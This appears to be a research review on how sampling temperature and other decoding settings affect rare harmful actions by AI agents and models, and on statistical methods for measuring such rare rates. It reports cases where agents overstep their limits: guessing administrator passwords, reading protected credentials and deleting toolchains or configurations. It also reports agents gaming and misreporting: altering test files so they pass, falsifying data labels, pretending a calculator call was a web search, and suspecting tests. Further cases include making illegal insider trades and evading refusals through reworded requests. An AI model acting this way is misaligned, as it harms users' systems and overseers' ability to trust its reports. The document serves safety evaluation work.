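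The developers publish little evidence alongside this advice, but independent results mostly agree with it. In *A State-Transition Framework for Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026), sampling at temperature 0.6 instead of decoding greedily reduced repetition significantly and improved accuracy. The KTH runs are a partial exception, since Qwen3-32B lost at most 1.6 points when Bjarnason and colleagues decoded greedily despite Qwen's warning.

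An operator who follows the newer advice and raises the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 makes rare destructive actions more likely. A destructive token with a probability of one in ten thousand at 1.0 is about 460 times more likely to be sampled there than at 0.6. This comparison holds for a single model, and a newer model may well give the destructive token a lower probability to start with. None of the developers mentions destructive actions as a reason for or against a temperature.

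### Whether a stuck agent turns to riskier fixes

There is good evidence that agents take more risks when they can't make progress. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) placed coding agents behind permanent obstacles. Some of them tried to guess administrator passwords, read protected credentials or alter the test files so that the tests would run a substitute for the locked code. Every detected unsafe request came after the agent had gathered enough evidence to stop. These requests occurred in 18.0% of the blocked runs for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 4.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 4.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. They largely disappeared when the agents had a tool for reporting that they were blocked, though 29 runs still contained one.

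*Agent Meltdowns* (2026) describes how an agent can escalate in small steps. One agent had to download a dataset from a website that kept refusing its requests because it had sent too many. It probed the site's directories, then tried an internet archive and a third-party proxy, and finally sent an unrequested email asking for the data.

Most of these actions are unsafe but not destructive. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) includes two user reports of deletions. In one, an agent trying to fix a missing header file removed the entire toolchain, the set of programs that builds the software. In the other, an agent corrupted a settings file during an installation and then deleted it, along with all the server configurations and access tokens in it. Individual reports like these don't show how often failed repairs end this way.

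A low temperature may cause more destructive actions by getting agents stuck, but this is still a hypothesis. The obstacles in *Knowing When to Stop* came from the environment, and an agent caught in its own repetition may behave differently. It may just repeat a harmless action, such as listing the same folder, until its budget runs out. A little randomness could help it break the loop and finish the task, but could also lead it to a more dangerous workaround.

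The KTH solve rates allow a rough guess at the size of the effect. For DeepSWE-preview, the share of failed runs rises from 68.6% at T = 1 to 79.6% at temperature zero with nano-agent, and from 65.6% to 80.8% with R2E-Gym. If only failed runs can contain a destructive action, and each failed run has the same chance of one at any temperature, the rate of destructive actions would rise by 16% with nano-agent and 23% with R2E-Gym. That is much smaller than the factor of 460 for a single unlikely token, but it could matter for an agent whose risk is concentrated in states where deletion is already the top choice, because a lower temperature offers no protection there. The increase would be larger if greedy runs also spent longer stuck before they failed.

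## What experiments with different decoding settings have found

When researchers ran the same tests at several temperatures, some models misbehaved about ten times as often at higher temperatures, one misbehaved less often, and several hardly changed. None of these experiments counted destructive tool calls. Most tested whether small open models would answer harmful requests in text, and they measured rates of a few percent or more, hundreds of times higher than one in ten thousand. These experiments can still show which patterns predicted by the odds rule appear in real models.

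### Medical orders at two temperatures

The experiment closest to agent actions comes from medicine. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) used MedAgentBench, a test environment in which an agent looks up patients on a hospital record server and orders tests, drugs or referrals. They took 50 tasks that can involve an order or a new entry in the record, and ran each of two small models on every task five times at T = 0.05 and five times at T = 0.7, for a total of 1,000 runs.

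They then compared the orders from the five runs of each task. They counted the runs as different if the orders went to different addresses on the server or differed in any of their content, or if only some runs sent an order.

| | Qwen3-4B, T = 0.05 | Qwen3-4B, T = 0.7 | Llama-3.1-8B, T = 0.05 | Llama-3.1-8B, T = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with an order in at least one run | 20 | 20 | 21 | 43 |
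| Orders differed between runs | 3 | 10 | 11 | 43 |
| Order missing from some runs | 0 | 4 | 1 | 26 |
| Different clinical content | 0 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| Average pass rate | 31% | 30% | 22% | 18% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the number of tasks with differing orders rose from 11 of 21 to 43 of 43 at T = 0.7. This increase overstates the loss of consistency, because the model also placed orders in about twice as many tasks. In the 20 tasks where it placed orders at both temperatures, the number with differing orders rose from 10 to 20.

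The other 23 tasks are more informative about rare actions. In each, the model placed no order in any of five runs at T = 0.05, which is nearly greedy, but placed an order in at least one of five runs at T = 0.7. Some of these orders may have been correct, since the study did not separate them from orders placed in tasks where the right response was to order nothing. The odds rule predicts the difference between the two temperatures. Going from T = 0.7 to T = 0.05 raises the odds to the 14th power, so a token with a 20% chance at 0.7 has a chance of about four in a billion at 0.05.

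Even at T = 0.05, the orders differed in 11 tasks. Rounding errors are an unlikely cause, because greedy decoding on the same machine always returned identical text when the machine handled one request at a time. Near-ties between tokens can make runs differ even without rounding errors, since at T = 0.05 a token only 0.05 logits behind the top one still has a 27% chance of being sampled.

The benchmark's own score showed little of this. Llama's pass rate fell by four points and Qwen's by one. In 22 of Llama's 43 tasks at T = 0.7, the grader failed all five runs, although the orders were different.

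Bellibatlu and colleagues measured inconsistency rather than harm, and MedAgentBench never carries out the orders. No agent passed all five runs of a task while changing what it ordered, so the experiment shows agents failing in different ways, not agents that are usually right and occasionally dangerous. The type of failure also depended on numerical precision. When the researchers reran Qwen3-4B at T = 0.7 with 8-bit weights, orders were missing from some runs in 12 of 22 tasks, up from 4 of 20 with 4-bit weights, but orders no longer went to different addresses.

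At T = 0.7 the sampler also used top-p 0.9, which nearly always removes a token with a probability of one in ten thousand. The differences therefore came almost entirely from fairly likely tokens, like the 10% choices in the staged deletion.

### Insider trading

Henselmans and Prinzhorn (2025) tested six frontier models for the Aithos Foundation, which studies the reliability of AI decisions. Their paper, *Low Temperature Evaluations*, uses an insider-trading scenario that other researchers had published. The model plays a trading agent at a company in financial trouble, receives a tip about a merger that is not yet public, and has to decide whether to trade on it illegally. That decision is the only outcome counted, whereas runs in the medical tasks could be wrong in different ways.

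For DeepSeek and Qwen, the rate of illegal trades rose from about 3–5% at a temperature of 0 to about 30–50% at 0.7. It rose most steeply below 0.3, and DeepSeek's rate had already reached about 50% at 0.5. Mistral's rate was high at 0 and fell as the temperature rose. The rates for Claude and GPT models stayed near zero at every temperature tested.

All runs of a given model started from the same text, so an exactly repeatable greedy decoder would have produced a rate of either 0% or 100%. The 3–5% rate at temperature zero probably comes from small numerical differences between runs, which also made the greedy coding agents' runs diverge in the KTH experiment. Henselmans and Prinzhorn saw results at temperature zero vary by 3–10% from run to run.

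### Why the curves rise, fall or stay flat

It would be natural to read DeepSeek's rising curve as spread risk and Mistral's falling curve as concentrated risk. The second reading is reasonable but the first is probably wrong, as three invented prompts show. In each of them a single token decides whether the model does something harmful:

| Harmful tokens at T = 1 | Greedy | T = 0.1 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 |
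|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 60%, against a harmless 40% | 100% | 98% | 79% | 69% | 64% | 60% |
| Two of 30%, against a harmless 40% | 0% | 10% | 43% | 53% | 57% | 60% |
| One of 0.01%, against a harmless 99.99% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.000001% | 0.0002% | 0.01% |

The first two prompts both lead to harm 60% of the time at T = 1, but their curves go in opposite directions. In the first, the harmful token is the most likely one, as in case B's dangerous state, and the curve has the same shape as Mistral's. In the second, the most likely token is harmless, and the probabilities are the same as in the earlier choice between `python`, `rm` and `find`. Its curve looks much like DeepSeek's, with a low rate of harm at T = 0, a steep rise below T = 0.3 and about 50% at T = 0.5.

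Spread risk from a single very unlikely token can't produce a curve like DeepSeek's, because such a token has practically no chance of being sampled at T = 0.5. DeepSeek's illegal trade was therefore a likely action that greedy decoding didn't select, which is concentrated risk in the terms used for deletions.

A curve can also rise because a higher temperature changes the text the model writes before it trades, which can make its reasoning lead to a trade more often. A falling curve can also mean that the model's output has become too confused to count as a violation. The rates alone don't distinguish these explanations, but restarting the model from different points in its reasoning would help to do so.

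Spread risk would look like the third row, which appears as a flat line at zero in any test of ordinary size. The results for Claude and GPT are flat lines near zero, so they fit both a model that would never make the trade and one that makes it once in 10,000 runs. An action with a 1 in 10,000 chance per run has only a 3% probability of appearing at all in 300 trials. Its rate could rise fiftyfold between T = 0.7 and T = 1 without a test of that size showing any change.

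### How much depends on the wording

A curve for one prompt is also a poor guide to results for another. Aithos Foundation's follow-up, *Minor Wording Changes Produce Major Shifts in AI Behavior*, kept the temperature at 0.7 and top-p at 0.95 and tested 36 versions of the scenario that changed names, punctuation or wording but preserved the dilemma. It ran each version 300 times on seven models.

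Changing only the company's name from Meridian Partners to Phoenix Asset Management raised the rate at which Llama-3.3-70B made the trade from 43.0% to 88.3%. If the trade depended on a single token with one alternative, greedy decoding would never make it at Meridian and always make it at Phoenix. The rate would then rise with temperature at Meridian and fall at Phoenix, so an experimenter who tested only one name would have reported only one of these trends.

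Coding agents constantly encounter this kind of variation, because every project has its own folder names. Nobody has shown that a folder name affects deletions as strongly as a company name affected these trades, but the result is a reason to expect an agent's risk to vary a great deal between states that look alike to a person.

The published scenario may also be unusual. In the four models that made illegal trades, the original wording led to more violations on average than the rewritten versions. Aithos Foundation suggests that the wording may contain cues that people don't notice, or that the models may have learned the behaviour from the published research. A later post, *published safety prompts may create evaluation blind spots*, develops the second explanation and recommends testing with families of unpublished prompts. The temperature curves for DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral could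 partly reflect such an effect.

### Refusals that change from run to run

Studies of refusals cover many more prompts but average over them, which can hide changes in opposite directions. Suppose that at T = 1 a model gives a harmful answer to one prompt 60% of the time and to another 40% of the time, and that one token decides whether it refuses. Lowering the temperature raises the first rate exactly as much as it lowers the second, so the average is 50% at every temperature. But the chance that five responses to the same prompt include both a refusal and a harmful answer rises from zero under greedy decoding to 91% at T = 1.

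*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured how often a model's compliance with a harmful request changes when the request is repeated. Four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters each answered 876 harmful requests five times at each of four temperatures, giving 70,080 responses. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. The share of requests whose five labels were not all the same averaged 7.8% at temperature 0, 13.9% at 0.3, 16.8% at 0.7 and 19.4% at 1.

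The models differed a good deal. The rate of changed answers rose from 5.1% to 23.6% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 4.9% to 12.6% for Gemma 3 12B. Qwen3 8B changed its answer more often at T = 0.3 than at temperature zero, but its rate levelled off at about 18% at higher temperatures.

More changes did not mean more harm, as the rate of full compliance was lowest at T = 1, at 3.0%. Larsen suggests answers at that temperature may have been less coherent rather than safer. Many of the changes were between refusal and partial help. With all temperatures pooled, 24.9% of requests received more than one label, but only 11.4% did when partial help counted as refusal.

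Some of the changes came from the judge. Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical greedy answers to each of 154 requests, but the judge labelled nine of these sets inconsistently. For Llama, this happened in one of 643 cases. The 7.8% at temperature zero therefore reflects both numerical differences and inconsistent labels. A judge with an error rate like this would be useless for finding a one-in-ten-thousand event, because most of the events it flagged would be mistakes.

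The instability varied widely by topic. Of 112 requests for copyrighted material, 89.3% were unstable, meaning in this study that fewer than 16 of 20 answers had the same label, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm were unstable. Larsen attributes the difference to safety training, which gives clear guidance on self-harm but may leave it unclear whether reproducing a copyrighted text counts as harm. It could be similarly unclear to a coding agent whether "clean the folder" permits a deletion, and the decoding setting would then matter most in those states.

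### When temperature raised the average

In one refusal study, the average did rise with temperature, but only for one of two model families. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) further trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on harmless questions and answers, a process known to weaken refusals. They used two datasets and repeated each training run five times with different random seeds. They then gave the models the 440 harmful requests in the SORRY-Bench benchmark at temperatures of 0 and 0.7.

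The Llama-based models always fulfilled more harmful requests on average at T = 0.7, but temperature had no discernible effect on the Mistral-based models. The results for individual Llama-based models overlapped so much that a researcher who tested only one of them could have drawn the opposite conclusion. In the most extreme case, models that differed only in their random training seed fulfilled from 73% to 82% of the requests.

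With rates that high, compliance must be the usual response to many of the requests. The Mistral result may be another case where compliance rises with temperature on some prompts and falls on others, so the changes cancel out. This is a guess, because Fraser and colleagues didn't report how the results for each prompt changed with temperature.

The experiments also used min-p 0.1 at T = 0.7, which, like greedy decoding, practically rules out a token with a one in ten thousand chance. A single very unlikely token therefore does not explain why the Llama-based models did worse at the higher temperature.

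### Sweeps that include truncation

For truncation, the most detailed numbers come from Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*. They tested one version of OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, at six temperatures with top-p 0.9. At T = 1 they also tried top-k 50 and min-p 0.1. The model answered 436 requests from SORRY-Bench and 1,200 from a second benchmark, AILuminate, once each. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether the answers were unsafe, and SORRY-Bench's own judge separately assessed whether they fulfilled the request:

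| T | Truncation | Unsafe, SORRY-Bench | Unsafe, AILuminate | Fulfilled, SORRY-Bench's judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | top-p 0.9 | 3.9% | 5.4% | 14.7% |
| 0.3 | top-p 0.9 | 3.7% | 5.4% | 12.6% |
| 0.7 | top-p 0.9 | 3.0% | 5.2% | 12.2% |
| 1 | top-p 0.9 | 3.4% | 6.0% | 15.6% |
| 1 | top-k 50 | 4.1% | 6.4% | 16.3% |
| 1 | min-p 0.1 | 3.0% | 6.4% | 13.0% |
| 1.3 | top-p 0.9 | 8.3% | 14.1% | 5.7% |
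| 1.6 | top-p 0.9 | 5.7% | 11.2% | 0.0% |

Temperatures up to T = 1 made little difference. On SORRY-Bench, the unsafe rates ranged from 3.0% to 4.1%, a difference of five answers. When Latif and colleagues ran the greedy setting a second time, the rate was 3.0% instead of 3.9%. Repeating the same setting therefore changed the result about as much as raising the temperature from zero to T = 1.

The choice among the three truncation rules also made no visible difference to unsafe answers that the model gives several percent of the time. In principle, top-k should let through more very unlikely tokens than the other two rules, but the comparison is too small to show whether this causes rare harmful answers. If such a token made one answer in 10,000 harmful, the expected number among 1,200 answers would be 0.12.

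The judges disagree above T = 1. At T = 1.3, Claude Haiku rated more than twice as many answers unsafe, while the share of requests that SORRY-Bench's judge rated as fulfilled fell by almost two thirds. At T = 1.6, SORRY-Bench's judge rated none as fulfilled, which Latif and colleagues attribute to degenerate output. Whether OLMo 3 was more dangerous at T = 1.3 depends on which judge is right about half-coherent answers. This would be easier to determine for an agent that uses tools, because its commands run only if they are valid.

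Other changes had far larger effects than varying the temperature between zero and one. Before instruction training, the same OLMo model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of the SORRY-Bench requests, compared with 3.0% afterwards. Another small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, fulfilled 13.1% of the requests in their original wording and 91.5% in the most effective rewording. Instruction training alters the logits and rewording alters the state, and both must often have changed the model's preferred answer.

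The curve is not always flat up to T = 1, though. In *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making Before Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained reasoning models to decide whether to refuse before they start to reason. They varied the temperature, top-p and top-k for two of these models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Harmful requests generally succeeded more often as any of the three settings became looser. Temperature had the largest effect, and on WildJailbreak, a benchmark of disguised harmful requests, the success rate rose sharply above T = 0.8.

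Chen and colleagues published these results as curves without a table of rates, and the judge they used here, GPT-4o-mini, differed from their main judge by around 10%, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size. For comparison, the 7-billion-parameter model failed to refuse 18.8% of the WildJailbreak requests in the main test, at T = 0.6 and top-p 0.95.

The disguised requests may explain why temperature changes below T = 1 affected these models but not OLMo 3. OLMo 3 received plain requests and probably refused most of them with near certainty, so lowering the temperature or raising it moderately didn't change the outcome. A model is less certain to refuse a disguised request. If one token decides whether it refuses, raising T from 0.6 to 1 increases a 10% chance of failing to refuse to 21%, and a one-in-a-million chance to one in 4,000.

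That last increase is far larger, a factor of 250 rather than two, but a test with 250 requests would most likely not detect it.

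## Measuring a one-in-ten-thousand rate

A test with no destructive actions still gives an upper bound on their rate. If the chance per run is p, the probability of no destructive actions in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After n clean runs, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. This bound is 1% after 300 clean runs and one in 10,000 after 30,000.

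The bound applies to whichever unit the tester counts, such as steps or runs. An agent that takes 200 steps per run takes 30,000 steps in 150 runs. If none of those steps is destructive, its rate of destructive actions per step is probably below one in 10,000, but its rate of runs with a destructive action could still be 2%.

Small samples can miss rare behavior, as a test reported in OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra shows. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task, and Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. With only 100 runs of Astra, Apollo would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsified labels. In another 20,000 runs, the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, and Astra falsified nothing. This puts its rate with that prompt below about one in 6,700, at 95% confidence.

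Estimating a rate takes far more runs than bounding it. A count of k events has a relative error of roughly 1/√k, so an estimate within 10% needs about 100 events, or a million runs at a rate of one in 10,000. For a rate of one in 100,000, *SCARCE* (2026) puts the number of runs needed at ten million. A tester comparing two decoding settings needs roughly 230,000 runs at each to reliably tell a rate of one in 10,000 from two in 10,000.

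The bound holds only for the decoding setting tested, since the same model can fail far more often at a higher temperature.

The 3/n bound also assumes that the tester recognises every destructive action. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a monitor that caught 97.6% of severe misbehaviour in 21 real transcripts, but only 69% in 63 borderline ones. OpenAI also removed the relevant category from the monitor's instructions to imitate an unknown kind of misbehaviour, and the monitor then rated less than half of the severe cases as severe. If a monitor misses half of the destructive actions, the bound doubles to 6/n.

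### Many answers from one state, or one answer from many

A tester can use 30,000 runs in two ways. Sampling many answers from one state measures the chance of a destructive action in that state. Sampling one answer from each of many states measures the overall rate, provided that each kind of state appears as often in the test as in real use.

Most tests sample several states and draw several answers from each, which can produce a misleadingly low bound when the risk is concentrated in a few states. In case B, one state in 6,000 gives the destructive action a 60% chance. If a test draws 100 answers from each of 300 states, the chance that it includes a dangerous state is only about 5%. The test will almost certainly record no destructive actions, and a tester who puts n = 30,000 into the formula will report a bound of one in 10,000. The correct n is 300, the number of states, which gives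 a bound of 1%. With one answer from each of 30,000 states, the agent would meet a dangerous state about five times and take the destructive action about three times. In case A, where every state carries the same small chance, the two designs work equally well.

The best design takes one answer from each of many states, then restarts the agent repeatedly from every state that led to a failure. The second stage needs few runs because it covers only those states. Failures also help the tester find the dangerous states, because an agent is 6,000 times as likely to fail in a state with a 60% chance of failure as in one with a 0.01% chance.

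One agent described earlier had half its risk spread over all states and the other half concentrated in one state in 12,000. About half its failures will recur in roughly 12 of 20 restarts, and the rest will almost never recur. The share of failures that recur is therefore an estimate of how much of the risk is concentrated. Ten failures are enough for a rough estimate, and at a rate of one in 10,000, finding them takes about 100,000 steps.

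The tester can also restart the agent from the same states at another temperature to see how this part of the risk would change. This misses states in which the agent fails only at the new temperature.

### What a single greedy answer misses

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, worded plainly and without jailbreaks. Each model answered every request once with greedy decoding and 10,000 times at T = 1, and a judge model classified the answers as harmful or not.

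| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, that is five requests with greedy decoding and about 232 with repeated sampling.

The nearly fiftyfold difference between Llama's two results doesn't establish which setting is safer to deploy, because it compares one greedy attempt with 10,000 attempts at T = 1. If each of the 232 requests counted in the 74% had a one-in-1,000 chance of a harmful answer, the average rate at T = 1 would be 0.074% per answer, far below the greedy rate of 1.6%. If each had a 10% chance, the average would be 7.4%. Both cases would produce the 74% in the table.

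It does show that a greedy test can't detect a small chance of harm. A developer who tests Llama greedily and then deploys it at T = 1 will get harmful answers to requests that passed the test. If the developer deploys it greedily too, it should give harmful answers to the same five requests every time and, apart from near-ties, to none of the others.

The judge's mistakes are unlikely to be the main explanation for this result, though with 10,000 answers per request even a very good judge could produce it by mistake. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests. But only 17.9% of requests to Olmo-3-7B had any flagged answer, so the judge's false alarm rate on Olmo can't be much higher than one in 50,000. The same rate on Llama's answers would account for at most 18% of requests, not 74%.

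### Importance sampling

Ten thousand answers to each of 313 requests come to more than three million answers per model. Angell and colleagues reduced this with importance sampling. They altered the model so that it gave harmful answers more often, sampled from the altered version, and corrected for the alteration afterwards:

estimate = (1/k) · Σ_i h(x_i) · p_orig(x_i) / p_alt(x_i)

Here k is the number of sampled answers, and h(x_i) is 1 if answer x_i is harmful and 0 otherwise. The fraction is the answer's weight, which is the probability that the original model writes exactly this text divided by the probability that the altered model does.

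Suppose the original model gives one particular harmful answer with probability 0.0001 and the altered model gives it with probability 0.2. Of 500 samples from the altered model, about 100 are harmful, and each of those has a weight of 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005. The weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, the original model's rate. Taking 500 samples from the original model would most likely have produced no harmful answer.

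Angell and colleagues built the altered model with activation steering. They recorded the original model's internal activations on safe and unsafe examples and took the difference between the two averages. Adding a multiple of this difference to the activations during generation makes harmful answers more likely. If the steering is too strong, the altered model produces answers that the original almost never would, and those answers get weights close to zero. They therefore blended the altered model's token probabilities with the original's and could switch back to the original model after the first few tokens. After the switch, each token is sampled with the same probability as in the original model, so the rest of the answer doesn't affect the weight.

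With 1,000 samples per request, the estimates mostly agreed with those from 10,000 plain samples. Angell and colleagues report that they needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 can be enough for a rate on the order of one in 10,000. The comparison with plain sampling is least reliable at that rate, because 10,000 plain samples contain only one harmful answer on average.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes how the method can fail when the altered model misses one of the ways to cause harm. In a variant of the example, the original model has two harmful answers, with probabilities of 0.00008 and 0.00002. The altered model raises the first to 0.2 but the second only to 0.0001, so the second has a 5% chance of appearing in 500 samples. The estimate is therefore usually about 0.00008, which is too low, but if the second answer appears once, its weight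 of 0.2 raises the estimate to about 0.00048, nearly five times the true rate of 0.0001. For deletions, this could happen if the altered model learned to use `rm` but not a Python script that does the same.

The wording of a request can matter more than any of these errors. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests 25 times each without changing the meaning. For a question on spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance that Llama-3.1-8B would give a harmful answer rose from about one in eight million with the original wording to 28% with the worst rewording. Plain sampling can't confirm the estimate for the original wording, but it did support the high estimates for rewordings.

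The method would be harder to apply to a coding agent. It needs access to the model's parameters, and the experiments covered only single answers from models that don't reason first. Angell and colleagues give a version for several turns, which multiplies the weights of all the turns together. Even a weight of 1.1 at each of 200 turns multiplies to 190 million, so a few runs could dominate the estimate.

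The probability p_orig in the formula depends on the temperature and truncation, and a tester can recompute it from saved logits without sampling again. One set of answers could therefore give estimates for T = 0.7, T = 1 and top-p 0.95, as long as the altered model covers the harmful answers that matter under each setting. This doesn't work for greedy decoding, which gives every text except one a probability of zero.

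### Splitting a rare event into stages

A tester can also estimate the rate with the unaltered model, one choice at a time. In the staged deletion, the agent must take the dangerous option four times in a row, with a 10% chance each time, so the overall probability is 0.0001. The tester can estimate the first probability from 1,000 samples, restart from states in which the agent took the dangerous option, estimate the second from another 1,000, and repeat this for the third and fourth. Multiplying the four estimates gives the overall rate with a relative error of about 19%, using 4,000 short samples. Plain counting would need about 280,000 runs to reach the same relative error.

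But somebody has to recognise the stages before the deletion happens. SCARCE is designed to learn them from data instead of relying on a hand-written score. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) shifts the sampling budget towards promising answers while the original model is still writing them. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) adapts methods from statistical physics, but its experiments measure the readability of children's stories rather than anything dangerous. None of these methods helps if the deletion depends on a single unlikely token, because there are no intermediate stages to find.

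### Finding rare states under greedy decoding

With greedy decoding, a tester has to estimate how often the agent meets a state in which the destructive action ranks first. Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a small version of this problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They estimated how often a particular token would have the highest logit when a language model was given random inputs.

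The experiments used very small models, with one, two or four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or random English words. To find the true rates, the researchers ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs and picked tokens that the model ranked as most likely between once in 100,000 and once in a billion times. Each method then had to estimate these rates with only 65,536 runs of the model, too few to measure them by counting.

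Wu and Hilton tried two approaches. The first again uses importance sampling, but over inputs rather than answers. It changes the input step by step to raise the target token's logit, then corrects the estimate for this search. It can work only if the search finds inputs that trigger the token.

The second approach, activation extrapolation, doesn't need any examples of the target output. Its main version splits the model's last internal activation into two parts and treats them as independent. Suppose the target token ranks first only when both parts are unusually large, and each is that large in one input in 10,000. In 65,536 inputs, the tester would see each part that large about six or seven times, but probably never both at once. Multiplying the two rates gives an estimate of one in 100 million.

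Both approaches were more accurate than plain counting, and importance sampling was generally the better of the two. For agents, the second approach is attractive because people may not think of the dangerous state in advance, as with the reused `$HOME` variable. But if the two parts tend to be large together, multiplying their rates gives the wrong answer.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, reran this benchmark and found that the winner depends on how one scores mistakes. Wu and Hilton's score for an estimate e of a true rate r was

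r/e − ln(r/e) − 1

The penalty is 6.7 points for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. It is infinite for an estimate of zero, which is a problem because importance sampling often returns zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates to avoid this, but the adjustment requires knowing the true rates. Parulekar and Liu's score stays finite at zero and lets the user set how much more heavily to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

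They also applied splitting to the model's activations. The method starts with many activation vectors, keeps those in which the target token is closest to ranking first, copies and slightly changes them, and repeats this until the target ranks first. If a tenth are kept in each of eight rounds, the estimate is one in 100 million. When underestimates and overestimates were penalized about equally, this method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied on the two-layer one. When underestimates were penalized much more, Wu and Hilton's extrapolation did best because it tends to overestimate. Someone deciding whether to give an agent access to a live database would probably prefer an overestimate.

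All of these inputs were random tokens, and the event was always a single token. This is very different from an agent deleting a folder after reading 50 files.

### Forecasting the worst state

A test covers far fewer states than a deployment, so the worst state in the deployment is probably worse than any in the test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones and colleagues try to predict how much worse. According to Parulekar and Liu, the method starts with the chance of a bad answer for each tested query and uses extreme value theory to forecast how the risk grows with the number of queries. Extreme value theory is a branch of statistics that extrapolates from the largest values in a sample, for instance from past floods to a worse one.

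In a simplified example, a tester measures the risk in each of 1,000 states. The hundredth-highest risk is one in 100,000, the tenth-highest is one in 10,000, and the highest is one in 1,000. Each time the share of states becomes ten times smaller, the risk becomes ten times larger. If this trend continues, the worst of 100,000 states should have a risk of about one in 10, although the highest risk the tester measured was one in 1,000.

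The individual risks are hard to measure. According to Angell and colleagues, Jones and colleagues found that repeated sampling took too much computation, so they used the probability of one fixed harmful text instead. Angell and colleagues replaced this probability with their own estimates. They used 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. This was a fairly easy test, since both groups came from the same 309 requests and the second was only about twice as large as the first.

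Extrapolation works if the dangerous states are extreme versions of ordinary ones, which they are not in case B. All the tested states would have almost no risk, so the trend would predict almost no risk in the untested states and miss the one state in 6,000 with a 60% risk.

### Replaying real conversations

The most direct way to test the right states is to take them from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI does this with the kind of simulation it ran for GPT-6 Astra, in which a new model rewrites the last reply in real conversations. The simulation samples one answer from each of many states, which appear about as often as they did in real use.

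OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compares its forecasts with what happened after release, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations and 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate is one in 10,000, a typical forecast is between one in 15,000 and one in 6,700.

Some forecasts were much worse. In "calculator hacking", a model uses a browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would do this in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Their GPT-5.4 forecasts were closer to the real rate than the previous model's rate was in only 11 of 20 categories, though they were closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

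To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations, so that any difference from the real rate had to come from the simulation. They found that the simulation caused most of the large errors. They suspect the main cause was a mismatch, since fixed, between the simulation's sampling pipeline and the one serving users. Such a mismatch could include different decoding settings.

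For coding agents, a second model also has to simulate the tools. In about 120,000 of OpenAI's internal coding sessions, a judge at first picked the simulated version as the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5% once the simulator had the original session, the code, records of earlier tool calls and read-only network access.

The simulation replays only the last turn, so it always starts from a state that an earlier model reached. If a new model leaves more half-deleted folders behind than the earlier one did, it will encounter fewer of them in the simulation than in real use. OpenAI also says its experiments could not measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages, so they could measure a rate of one in 10,000 but not a catastrophe that happens once in ten million conversations.

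### The rates in OpenAI's system cards

In a simulation, OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on the same 54,218 coding tasks. Astra received 34 severe flags (0.063%) and Sol received 73 (0.135%). The 95% confidence intervals are about 0.04% to 0.09% for Astra and 0.11% to 0.17% for Sol, so the improvement is probably real. Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol, which could have made Astra look better than it is. But when OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model showed such signs, the gap grew slightly, from 53% fewer flags for Astra to 57% fewer.

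OpenAI's April 2026 card gives a severe misbehaviour rate of 0.01%, or one in 10,000, for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 Thinking. The difference between the rates for GPT-5.5 and Sol doesn't show that severe misbehaviour became 13 times more common, because the tasks were different and OpenAI warns in the GPT-5.6 card that its severity levels are not directly comparable with earlier ones. By the time of Astra, OpenAI was also tracking 11 categories of misbehaviour instead of 6.

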